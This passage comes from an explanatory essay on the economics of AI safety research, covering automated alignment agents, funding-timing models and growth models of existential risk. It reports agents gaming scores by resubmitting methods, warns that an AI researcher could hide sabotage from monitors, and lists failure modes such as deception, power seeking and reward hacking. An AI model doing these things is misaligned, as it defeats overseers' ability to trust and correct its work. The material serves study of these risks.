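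Later work has not produced a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive and suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and computing power teams get, then observe the results. That would be expensive, so they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking computing power's share of research spending, which should rise as AI takes over work from people. Companies already keep the necessary accounts, but the share could also rise because experiments are getting bigger.

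All of these data concern AI research in general. Nobody has estimated the elasticity for safety research, and it may well be different. The near-zero estimate is probably too pessimistic for work that needs few chips, such as studying how a small model represents facts, but could be about right for work that needs many, such as testing whether a leading model behaves well over a week of independent work.

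### AI systems doing safety research

There is now some direct evidence that AI can do parts of alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a score of 0.97 for the agents and 0.23 for two human researchers. But according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production.

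Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a wider range of problems and checked more carefully whether the solutions carried over. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour for which public tests, or benchmarks, already exist:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
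| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it has shown it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
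| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of past research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. If an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result and posted it where the other agents could build on it. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability were rejected.

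For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never optimized for. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly reduced the bad behaviour in longer conversations with an automated auditor. These checks make it less likely that the agents had only learned to pass particular tests, but none of the checks involved a deployed system.

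For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Giving new groups of agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

Chen and colleagues caution that the comparison is not direct, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. A researcher with the same chips as the agents and two days to experiment might have done much better. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it benefited from luck in the scoring. The study is stronger evidence about cost. At about $4 an hour each, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, plus the cost of the chips for training. Eight hours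 of a researcher's time, at the study's rate of $150 an hour, cost $1,200 and produced one untested idea.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was optimizing for this audit, so the result is weaker than the scores make it look.

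In the task-based model's terms, the agents took over proposing, programming and testing methods, while people still chose the failures, built or selected the benchmarks, and wrote the rules. Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title is more accurate, because the agents need someone to first characterize a failure well enough to measure it.

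### Why safety work may be harder to automate

In capability research, developers train a model, test what it can do and try again, and the tests usually measure something close to what they care about. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that safety researchers often have no such measure. They can't release a powerful system where it could do serious harm to see whether it does, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests and weaker models, then judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues call many of these judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

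Their argument applies even if the AI researchers aren't hostile. Training an agent to win human approval also teaches it to produce work that looks right, so the errors that remain are those that reviewers are worst at noticing. Agents can also make mistakes that nobody thinks to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model under test what the test is for. Copies of one model share their training, so they are likely to share blind spots too. Suppose ten studies each have a 20 percent chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 10 million. But if there is a 1 percent chance of a blind spot that misleads every copy, the chance that all of them miss the danger is at least 1 percent, even after another thousand studies by the same model.

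Science usually corrects such errors eventually. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues reply that developers who wrongly conclude that a dangerous system is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

AI researchers may also cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported method. But the count includes only the cheating that the monitor detected, and the agents were not trying hard to hide it. An AI researcher that had its own goals and wanted to sabotage the work would have reason to hide it better.

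Several replies are partly convincing. Much safety work does have measurable results, and Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because a method's success can be measured on a fixed benchmark rather than judged by a person's impression. Human researchers also make systematic errors, so automated work only needs to be as reliable as theirs to be useful, though Bowkis and colleagues expect its errors to be harder to find. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automated researchers can also test and improve the methods people use to check AI work, including ways to detect hidden goals.

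Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to get trustworthy work on the hardest judgements. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't, but they would have to predict whether it does, since they can't measure it directly. Or they could break a hard judgement into pieces small enough for people to check, but they would still have to work out how to combine the pieces when their errors are correlated.

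In the bottleneck example, the speed-up depends heavily on how long checking takes. Suppose the 10 days of human work in the 100-day safety project are spent checking results. If the AI's mistakes are so hard to find that checking takes 20 days, the project runs only 4.8 times faster than before automation, instead of 9 times. If capability research needs only one day of human work in every 100, it runs 50 times faster, and safety research falls behind even though AI has sped it up. Automating half of the original 10 days of checking would raise the safety project's speed-up from 9 to about 17 times, provided that the automated checks catch the errors people would have caught.

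## Adding time: safety work as a stock that builds up

When safety research has a deadline, its timing matters as well as its amount. Results from one year remain available in the next, so the world's protection when a danger arrives comes from a stock of work built up over many years. To model this, we need a rule for how much each year's effort adds to the stock and another for how fast old work loses value. These rules largely determine whether a funder should spend now or save.

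### The research production function

Growth economists explain how an economy accumulates ideas with a research production function, in which new knowledge depends on current effort and on what people already know. For safety research we can write it as

yearly change in R = x^θ × R^ψ − λR

where R is the stock of research and x is the effort per year, in people or money.

The exponent θ is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and because some steps have to wait for others. Suppose θ is 0.3, and ψ and λ are zero. Ten units of effort spread evenly over ten years yield 10 × 1^0.3 = 10 units of research. The same ten units in a single year yield 10^0.3, or about 2. A funder who waits nine years and spends everything in the tenth therefore gets about a fifth of the research for the same money.

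Taken literally, the formula also implies that ten units spread over a thousand years would yield 251, because the first dollar of each year has an unlimited marginal return. Real teams need a minimum size, so the formula isn't reasonable for tiny budgets. In a model that uses it, the best plan will nearly always include some spending every year.

The exponent ψ describes how earlier results affect later work. It is positive if they supply tools, attract better researchers or break a problem into parts that more people can tackle, and negative if the remaining problems are harder or newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. If the stock is four times as large, the same effort adds twice as much when ψ is 0.5 and half as much when ψ is −0.5.

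Depreciation, λ, is the share of the stock that loses its value each year, for example because AI developers adopt a new kind of system and studies of the old kind no longer apply. At 3 percent a year, research has a half-life of 23 years. At 25 percent the half-life is 2.8 years, and one unit of effort a year for ten years leaves a stock of 3.7, compared with 10 if nothing depreciated. The stock would never exceed 4, however long the work continued at that pace.

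### Saving for a known deadline

Suppose a funder knows that the danger will arrive in exactly T years and cares only about the stock of research on that day. Suppose also that ψ is zero. The last dollar in each year should then add equally to the final stock, or the funder could gain by moving money between years. Waiting has two advantages: money earns interest at a rate r, and later work has less time to depreciate. Its disadvantage is that the final years become crowded. These effects balance when spending grows each year at the rate

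(r + λ)/(1 − θ)

The table shows what follows if the interest rate is 5 percent and the funder uses up all the money by the deadline.

| θ | Depreciation | Growth of spending | Initial spending, deadline in 10 years | Initial spending, deadline in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 11% a year | 7.1% of capital a year | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 16% | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 40% | 1.1% | Under 0.01% |
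| 0.3 | 25% | 43% | 0.9% | Under 0.01% |

When θ is closer to 1, rushing to spend just before the deadline wastes less money, so the funder should save more. The funder should also save more when safety work depreciates quickly. But nobody knows the deadline for the main existential risks, and any money left unspent when the danger arrives will not have improved safety.

### A model with an uncertain date

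Cook and Corlouer put these pieces together in October 2022. They imagined one funder who controls all the money that effective altruists had set aside for AI risk. The funder wants to maximize the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, turns out well. Each year the funder divides spending between research, x_R, and influence over AI developers, x_I, which comes from personal relationships, policy work or investment in the companies. With their main guesses filled in, money M, research R and influence I change as follows:

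- yearly change in M = rM − x_R − x_I
- yearly change in R = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R
- yearly change in I = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

They set the return r at 20 percent a year at first, falling towards 8.5 percent. Doubling research spending multiplies the yearly output of research by 1.23, and doubling influence spending multiplies the yearly gain in influence by 1.15. They chose a lower exponent on influence spending because the costs of gaining influence vary so widely, from about $100,000 a year for a community builder to perhaps $100 million for a stake in an AI company. Existing influence makes further influence easier to gain, so they put an exponent of 0.3 on I. But influence has a half-life of only 2.8 years, with a 90 percent interval from under three months to more than four years, because the leading AI developers may change.

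The factor c is the influence that a given budget buys compared with 2015. Cook and Corlouer guessed that competition for developers' attention had lowered it to 0.6 by 2022 and would eventually lower it to 0.02, which they describe as influence becoming 50 times more expensive. But in their formula, c multiplies the influence gained and money has an exponent of only 0.2, so a funder would need 30^5, or about 24 million, times as much money to offset the fall from 0.6 to 0.02. This helps explain why their optimal plans cut spending on influence so sharply after the 2030s.

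Research and influence combine through a CES function into what Cook and Corlouer call preparedness, Z:

Z = [γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

They set ρ at 0.3, an elasticity of substitution of about 1.4. If AGI arrives when preparedness is Z, the chance of success follows a logistic curve:

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(Z − Z₀)))

Z₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance, and l is the steepness of the curve. (Anyone rebuilding the model should know that its technical description prints this formula without the "1/", and that the printed signs make influence grow by 25 percent a year instead of decaying.)

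Finally, the date of AGI follows a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates. The funder maximizes the chance of success averaged over those dates:

∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. The discount rate of 2 percent a year mainly accounts for the chance of other catastrophes that would make the work useless. No formula gives the best plan, so Cook and Corlouer searched for it numerically, and they warn that the search can miss it.

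### How fast they advised funders to spend

The next table gives the three levels of difficulty they considered and the average share of capital spent each year from 2022 to 2030 under their best plans. The third column, calculated from their curve, gives the extra preparedness that would raise the chance of success to 50 percent.

| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI came at once | Extra preparedness needed for an even chance | Spending, median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
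|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 5.5 units | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 10% | 22 units | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 4% | 64 units | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The ranges in the last row reflect slightly different figures in their text. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3 percent a year, and concluded that the rate should be at least 5 percent and in some cases up to 35 percent. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near, but slower spending if it is distant, because the funder then has to save for years to have enough money to reach the steep part of the success curve.

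Following the best plan was often only slightly better than spending a constant 4 percent a year. The relative increase in the chance of success was 39 percent in the medium case with a 2030 median, but only 1.6 percent in the hard case with a 2050 median. In the hard case with a 2030 median, where the best plan spent 35 percent a year, the increase was 12 percent, which would raise a 5 percent chance of success to 5.6 percent.

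The model has diminishing returns to the total budget, even though its success curve is S-shaped. With budgets of $40 million, $400 million, $4 billion and $40 billion, the funder's discounted chance of success is 4, 9, 32 and 67 percent. On average, each extra $10 million adds about 0.13 percentage points between the first two budgets, 0.06 between the next two and 0.01 between the last two. Returns diminish because the low exponents on spending outweigh the increasing returns at the start of the S-curve.

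In most cases the best plan split the money about equally between research and influence, but the split depended on how well one could substitute for the other. As with people and money, adding to the scarcer one matters most when the two are poor substitutes. Cook and Corlouer believed that the community had much more research than influence, so in their model the funder should spend heavily on influence when the two are very poor substitutes. When they are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money goes to research, which lasts longer and has the higher exponent.

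Cook and Corlouer also varied ψ, which is zero in the main case. They set it at 0.5 for "parallel" research, where progress makes more work possible at once, and at −0.5 for "serial" research, where progress comes to depend on a few problems that only a few people can solve. Both changes raised the best rate of spending. The parallel result is easy to explain, since early work makes all later work more productive. The serial result surprised them, and they left it for later study.

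A plausible explanation uses accumulated effort, F, which is the sum of x^θ over all past years. If research starts from nothing and doesn't depreciate, R is proportional to F^(1/(1 − ψ)). Doubling F then quadruples R in the parallel case but multiplies it by only 1.6 in the serial case. When research is serial, the first work achieves the most, and only that work will be complete if AGI comes early. An extra dollar therefore does the most good in that case, and a funder who wants to prepare for it has to spend soon.

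### Why the advice is now history

The model has about 40 free parameters. Cook guessed their values, and said he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more. He made an arithmetic error in calculating the depreciation rate. He guessed that between 1 and 30 percent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050, but converted this into a yearly rate by dividing by 38 years instead of 28. His guess implies depreciation of between 4 and 16 percent a year. The model uses 3 percent, which would leave 43 percent of the research useful in 2050, more than his upper estimate of 30 percent.

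The endowment estimate was a bigger problem. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion of wealth committed to effective altruism, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. They assumed that roughly 15 percent of the total was for AI risk and started the funder with $4 billion. FTX went bankrupt the following month. Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, the same method gives about $2.3 billion, and the movement's wealth would have grown by only about 6 percent a year since 2015, rather than the 20 percent they used. In their tests, slower growth and a smaller endowment both lowered the best spending rate.

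Cook tested the guesses in November 2022 by drawing nearly all the parameters from probability distributions. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8 percent a year before then and 6 percent after. These results used few samples, but they are better evidence than any single cell of the table because they don't depend on one set of guesses. They supported spending somewhat faster than the 3 percent rate at the time, but gave little support to 35 percent.

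Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was leaving out research that the funder doesn't pay for. If companies and universities would do most of the work anyway, it hardly matters when the funder spends its money. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI and that AI never speeds up safety research.

Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is at most a year or so away, after which the funder can make a last effort. They guessed that research money would achieve very little by then and lowered its exponent to 0.05. But whether a lower exponent means less research depends on the unit of money. In millions, a budget of $100 million a year is 100, which yields 4.0 units of research a year at an exponent of 0.3 and 1.3 at 0.05. In billions, it is 0.1, which yields 0.50 and 0.89, so the lower exponent makes last-minute work more productive.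 This makes their finding that a short alarm raises the chance of success by 36 percent unreliable, but it doesn't affect the main results, which assume no alarm.

### Whether early work is wasted

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the best time to do a piece of work depends on what kind of work it is. People are "nearsighted" about the future, so somebody who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find that a different kind mattered, or that AI companies would have solved the problem anyway. Surveys at the time suggested that AGI was probably 25 to 35 years away, and he thought that research this specific might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

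In a stock model, nearsightedness acts like depreciation. If safety work loses nine tenths of its value over 30 years, it depreciates at 7.7 percent a year. Under the deadline rule with θ at 0.3, raising depreciation from 3 to 7.7 percent lowers initial spending for a 30-year deadline from 1.1 to 0.3 percent of capital.

Ord thought that other kinds of work should come early. Changing a mistaken strategy does more good the sooner it happens. Education and better management raise the value of all the work that follows, and recruitment can multiply the amount of it. He suggested that an hour spent building a movement early might produce a hundred hours of work later, at least until the movement had reached most of the people who would naturally join. Money, political influence and supporters also keep their value when priorities change, so they depreciate more slowly than specific research.

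He saw one reason to start specific research early, which he called serial depth. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and deep research may also have many stages that must be done in order. This means a low θ in the research production function, since extra people can't replace years. He was least sure of this consideration, because the examples he knew from business needed only a couple of years' head start.

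Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that the date might turn out to be early, and that only people already working could prepare for that. He compared work useful if AGI came within 20 years with work useful if it came in the 50 years after that. For a little extra work,

value for "soon" / value for "later" = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (total work on "later" / total work on "soon")

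Relevance measures how well today's work fits the eventual problem. The last factor assumes logarithmic returns, so the value of an extra hour is inversely proportional to the total work the problem will ever receive. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave him estimates, with medians of 0.22 for the first factor, 1.5 for the second and 10 for the third. The product is 3.3, which implies that extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though AGI was much less likely to come early.

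If returns grew with the square root of total work, the last factor would be about 3.2 instead of 10, and the two kinds of work would be about equally valuable. If returns were linear, the factor would disappear and work on the later scenario would be three times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that his models' results depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. The estimates also vary widely, and the result can be anywhere from 0.12 to 153 depending on whether the lowest or highest value of each is used.

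He then considered the opposite extreme, in which all work attracts further work and each field grows exponentially. A 1 percent addition to a field today then keeps the field 1 percent larger forever, and with logarithmic returns that is worth the same whenever AGI arrives. An extra hour is a larger percentage of a smaller field, so the value of work on "soon" relative to "later" becomes the ratio of their probabilities, 0.22, times the ratio of past work on "later" to past work on "soon". The median estimate of the ratio of past work was 3, which gives 0.66 and makes work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He concluded that work on the later scenario should mainly aim to attract more people, as Ord had recommended, but that researchers were probably neglecting the early scenario. In *Broad Timelines*,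 Ord also argues for taking the uncertainty seriously, and says it matters most for how people working on AI divide the work among themselves.

### Saving money and training people

Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model than Cook and Corlouer's. Once a decade, donors choose how much of their capital to spend on safety research and invest the rest. The date of AGI and the amount of research needed to make it safe both follow log-normal distributions. If the donors have paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and the donors get utility equal to the logarithm of their remaining money; otherwise, everyone dies.

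With a median date around 2050, the best rate of spending peaked at about 3 percent a year. With a median ten years away, it was 5 percent a year for the first decade and 1 to 2 percent afterwards. With a median a century away, it was zero for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year.

These rates are well below most of Cook and Corlouer's, partly because of two assumptions. Dickens assumes that donors can turn any sum into research instantly, which sets θ to 1, so spending quickly wastes nothing and there is less reason to start early. In Cook and Corlouer's model θ is 0.3, and it is best to spend some money now even if the deadline is distant. Dickens also assumes that donors will have a use for money after AGI. In an earlier draft without this assumption, the best plan was to spend much more each decade, and in some conditions to spend everything at once. Dickens's 5 percent ceiling therefore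 doesn't apply to donors who expect money to be of little use after AGI.

When a commenter asked about people instead of money, Dickens suggested treating recruitment and training as an investment. If today's workforce has 1 percent of the capacity that safety will require, capacity-building returns 20 percent a year, and the median date is 2050, the best plan is to do nothing but build capacity until 2050 and then put about 30 percent of each decade's labour into research.

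That version assumes each researcher's labour can be used only once. Dickens also tried letting researchers stay on, with 3 percent leaving each year. He still found that everyone should build capacity for the first three decades, though he wasn't sure he had modelled it correctly. The 20 percent annual return largely determines the result. At that rate, the workforce grows 237-fold in 30 years and goes from 1 percent of the required capacity to all of it in about 25. If recruitment slows as a movement grows, as Sempere and Trammell assume, the case for postponing all research no longer holds. The plan also leaves nobody doing research if AGI arrives early.

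Cook and Corlouer's second model gave a similar result. The funder holds a stock of skills, people and trust that grows by 40 percent a year at first, and can use it up on work with immediate but short-lived benefits, such as applying safety methods to current systems. That work loses 50 percent of its value a year. With median AGI dates of 2040 and 2050, the best plans used at most about 3 percent of the stock a year on such work, with the most effort coming after AGI's most likely date. Research that stays useful for decades can sensibly begin decades before AGI, unlike work that stays useful for only a year or two.

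### Delay as an input

In all these models the date of AGI is beyond anyone's control. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks instead how long people should wait before launching AI far more capable than humans, if each year of delay makes the launch safer. The probability of catastrophe at launch starts at p₀ and falls exponentially:

p(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt)

Here r is the rate of safety progress. The model is equivalent to one with a stock of safety knowledge, S, that multiplies risk by e^(−S), grows by r every year regardless of spending, and never depreciates.

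Delay has a cost because Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He gives them 40 more years on average, a yearly death rate of 2.5 percent, and assumes that a successful launch would cure ageing and raise their life expectancy to 1,400 years. Another year of waiting removes a share r of the remaining risk, but exposes everyone to a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch. People should wait until

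p(t) = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after it, 1/1,400. If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, they should launch once the risk falls to about 19 percent. If it removes half each year, they should wait until the risk is 3.4 percent. His formula gives these delays:

| Initial risk | 1% of risk removed a year | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
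|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | None | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are longest in the middle of each row, because waiting is pointless when progress is very slow, unless the risk is extreme, and the work is soon done when progress is very fast.

Most readers will be alarmed that the planner stops waiting at a 19 percent chance of extinction, and that threshold comes more from the planner's values than from the returns to safety work. Suppose instead that the planner cares only about whether humanity survives, and that other dangers carry an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. That figure replaces the death rate in the model, and the planner should wait until the risk being reduced is below 1 percent. If that risk starts at 20 percent and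 falls by a tenth each year, the wait is 29 years instead of eight months. Bostrom leaves this perspective for later work.

The model also omits spending, but we can add it. If safety progress scales with spending to the power 0.3, doubling the budget raises r by 23 percent. For an initial risk of 50 percent and yearly progress of 10 percent, doubling the budget shortens the best delay only from 9.4 to 8.9 years, but it cuts the risk at launch from 19 to 16 percent. Most of the benefit of a larger budget therefore comes from making the launch safer.

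In a more elaborate version, Bostrom lets the rate of safety progress change over time. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once developers have built AGI but not released it, researchers can study the system itself and use it as an assistant. He therefore expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. In this model, the best plan is often to pause for a few months to a few years before releasing the AGI. It can even be worth reaching AGI sooner so that this productive period starts earlier.

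Bostrom also lets developers test the system during the pause. In his example, a system with a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 90 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent chance passes 80 percent of the time. One pass does little to distinguish these two systems, but a system with a 95 percent chance of causing catastrophe will usually fail repeatedly. Developers can then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which a fixed launch date would not allow. He warns that a badly run pause could do harm, for instance by moving the work to less careful developers or letting faster chips accumulate for a sudden leap later.

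Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive in the months when AGI exists but has not been released. Cook and Corlouer instead guessed that extra research money would buy almost nothing after a warning, because only a few highly skilled people, perhaps all inside one company, would have the information and tools to contribute. Neither side has data to support its view. If researchers need the finished system to make progress, funders should keep money and trained people in reserve and arrange access to the system in advance. If the work consists of many stages that each take years, a reserve will come too late to help.

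## Weighing safety against consumption and growth

Money spent on safety can't also be spent on food, houses or holidays. Economic growth brings new dangers, but it also makes people richer, so giving up some consumption hurts them less. Economists have built models of the whole economy to find out which effect is larger. The output of these models is still a hazard rate, but the inputs are all of a society's workers, scientists and ideas.

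### Why richer societies buy more safety

Nine years before his model of spending on AI, Charles Jones published a growth model in which researchers choose between looking for ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. Life-saving ideas, such as new drugs and safer cars, lower each person's yearly chance of dying. Workers likewise make either ordinary goods or life-saving ones.

The outcome depends on how fast marginal utility, the benefit of one more dollar of consumption, falls as people get richer. Economists often write utility as

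u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where c is consumption per person and ū is a constant that reflects how good it is to be alive. The exponent γ sets the speed of the fall: doubling consumption divides marginal utility by 2^γ. When γ is 1, the second term becomes ln c.

Dividing u(c) by consumption times marginal utility gives the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who extended Jones's model to existential risk, assumed this value is 4 today. For example, it is 4 for a person who consumes $20,000 a year and values a year of life at $80,000. The table shows how the value changes as people get richer.

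| γ | Value at $20,000 a year | At $40,000 | At $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 19 |

With γ at 1.5, a person four times as rich would give up ten years' consumption for an extra year of life. A second car adds little to a comfortable life, but another year gives the person more time to enjoy what they already have.

A rising value of life doesn't guarantee a rising safety budget, because past spending has already removed some of the danger. At the best allocation,

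life-saving spending / consumption = β × mortality × value of remaining life

where β is the percentage by which mortality falls when life-saving goods increase by 1 percent. Suppose both kinds of goods double. Mortality falls by a factor of 2^β, while the value of life, once people are rich, rises by a factor of about 2^(γ−1). The right side therefore grows only if γ − 1 is greater than β. If β is 0.3 and γ is 1.5, it grows by 15 percent and people move into life-saving work. If γ is 1.2, it shrinks by 7 percent and they move out.

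Jones's 2016 paper also contains a "Russian roulette" model, in which each new technology might kill everyone. With γ at 1.5 and the starting value in the table, people would accept up to a 13 percent chance of extinction to double their consumption, but only 8 percent for the next doubling and 6 percent for the one after that. The risk they would accept continues to fall toward zero as consumption grows.

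Most studies of investment and work decisions estimate γ to be above 1, as Aschenbrenner notes. That supports the shift towards safety, but the estimates come from people at today's incomes. The long-run results hold only if the same γ applies to people many times richer than anyone in the data.

### An economy that makes consumption and safety

Jones's model covers risks that people face separately, and ordinary consumption doesn't make those risks worse. Aschenbrenner wrote the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth* alone, as a 2019 draft that became a working paper in 2020. It changes Jones's model so that humanity faces one shared hazard and producing consumption goods adds to it.

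The economy makes consumption goods, C, and safety goods, H, which include pollution controls, nuclear treaties and equipment that keeps viruses inside laboratories. After simplification, the two production functions are

C = A^α × L_C and H = B^α × L_H

L_C and L_H are the workers in each sector, A and B are the stocks of ideas they use, and α is the output elasticity of ideas. If α is 1, doubling the ideas doubles what each worker makes. All workers can use an idea at once, so doubling both workers and ideas then quadruples output, which is a strong case of increasing returns to scale.

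Scientists add to each stock through the research production function from the previous section, without depreciation:

yearly change in A = S_A^θ × A^ψ

S_A is the number of scientists working on consumption. The equation for B has the same form and exponents, because Aschenbrenner saw no reason to think that safety research differs from other research. Society chooses how many people become scientists, how many scientists work on safety, and how many workers do.

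The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. The exponent ε is the percentage by which the hazard rises when consumption rises by 1 percent, and β is the percentage by which it falls when safety goods increase by 1 percent. Aschenbrenner's illustration uses ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, which gives these results:

| Change | Effect on the hazard |
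|---|---|
| C doubles, H stays the same | Rises 32% |
| H doubles, C stays the same | Falls 19% |
| Both double | Rises 7% |
| C doubles, H rises 2.52-fold | No change |
| H rises tenfold, C stays the same | Falls by half |

The third row follows from 2^(0.4−0.3) = 1.07, and the fourth from 2^(0.4/0.3) = 2.52. To keep the hazard constant, the ratio of safety goods to consumption goods must therefore rise by 26 percent each time consumption doubles. If 5 percent of workers make safety goods today and ideas grow equally fast in both sectors, half of all workers would have to make safety goods after consumption has doubled about 13 times.

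C and H are world totals, not amounts per person. If the population doubles and everyone lives as before, both totals double and the hazard still rises by 7 percent. Aschenbrenner calls the difference ε − β the scale effect and says it describes how fragile the world is. Earlier economists had assumed without comment that it was zero, which implied that spending a constant share of income on safety could hold risk constant forever.

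### When risk rises and then falls

The simplest policy gives safety a fixed share of workers and scientists. The hazard then grows at ε − β times the growth rate of the economy. With the illustration's exponents and an economy that grows by 2 percent a year, the hazard rises by 0.2 percent a year, and catastrophe is eventually certain. Nobody has measured these exponents, and a small change in them can reverse the result. If we swap them so that β is 0.4 and ε is 0.3, the hazard falls by 0.2 percent a year. Starting from 0.1 percent a year, the hazard then adds up to 0.5 over all future time, which gives humanity a 61 percent chance of lasting indefinitely.

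A planner can do better by changing the shares. Aschenbrenner's planner is impatient and discounts future utility at a rate ρ, yet still moves people into safety as they get richer. The rule is

safety workers / consumption workers = βδV/(1 − εδV)

where V is the value of the future in years of consumption. The numerator is the benefit of more safety. The denominator is the benefit of more consumption, after subtracting the damage it does by raising the hazard. In his simulation, the hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year and about 95 percent of workers make consumption goods. Those figures imply that V is roughly 160 years' consumption, close to the value of life in Jones's later work.

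In the simulation, the hazard is already much higher than it was some centuries ago, and it keeps rising for a while because the larger economy adds danger faster than people move into safety. Eventually the rising value of life outweighs this effect, and the hazard falls towards zero. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for income inequality. Workers move into safety first, and scientists follow much later.

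The fall is not guaranteed. The next table gives the long-run result for each combination of exponents.

| Policy | ε below β | ε somewhat above β | ε far above β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | Hazard falls to zero; survival possible | Hazard grows without limit; catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |
| Best policy, γ at most 1 | Hazard falls to zero; survival possible | Hazard settles at a constant level; catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |
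| Best policy, γ above 1 | Hazard falls to zero; survival possible | Hazard eventually falls to zero; survival possible | Catastrophe certain |

"Far above" has an exact meaning. Let k be the percentage by which output per worker eventually rises when the population grows by 1 percent, which in this model is αθ/(1 − ψ). Suppose the population grows at a rate n, consumption per person stays constant and nearly everyone works on safety. Total consumption then grows at n and total safety at (1 + k)n. The hazard can fall only if

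β × (1 + k) > ε

Aschenbrenner cites values of k from 0.5 to 2 for the economy as a whole. With ε at 0.4, β must be above 0.27 if k is 0.5, and above 0.13 if k is 2. His illustrative β of 0.3 is therefore only just high enough at the lower end of the range. He thought that end might be more realistic because recent evidence showed steeply diminishing returns to research.

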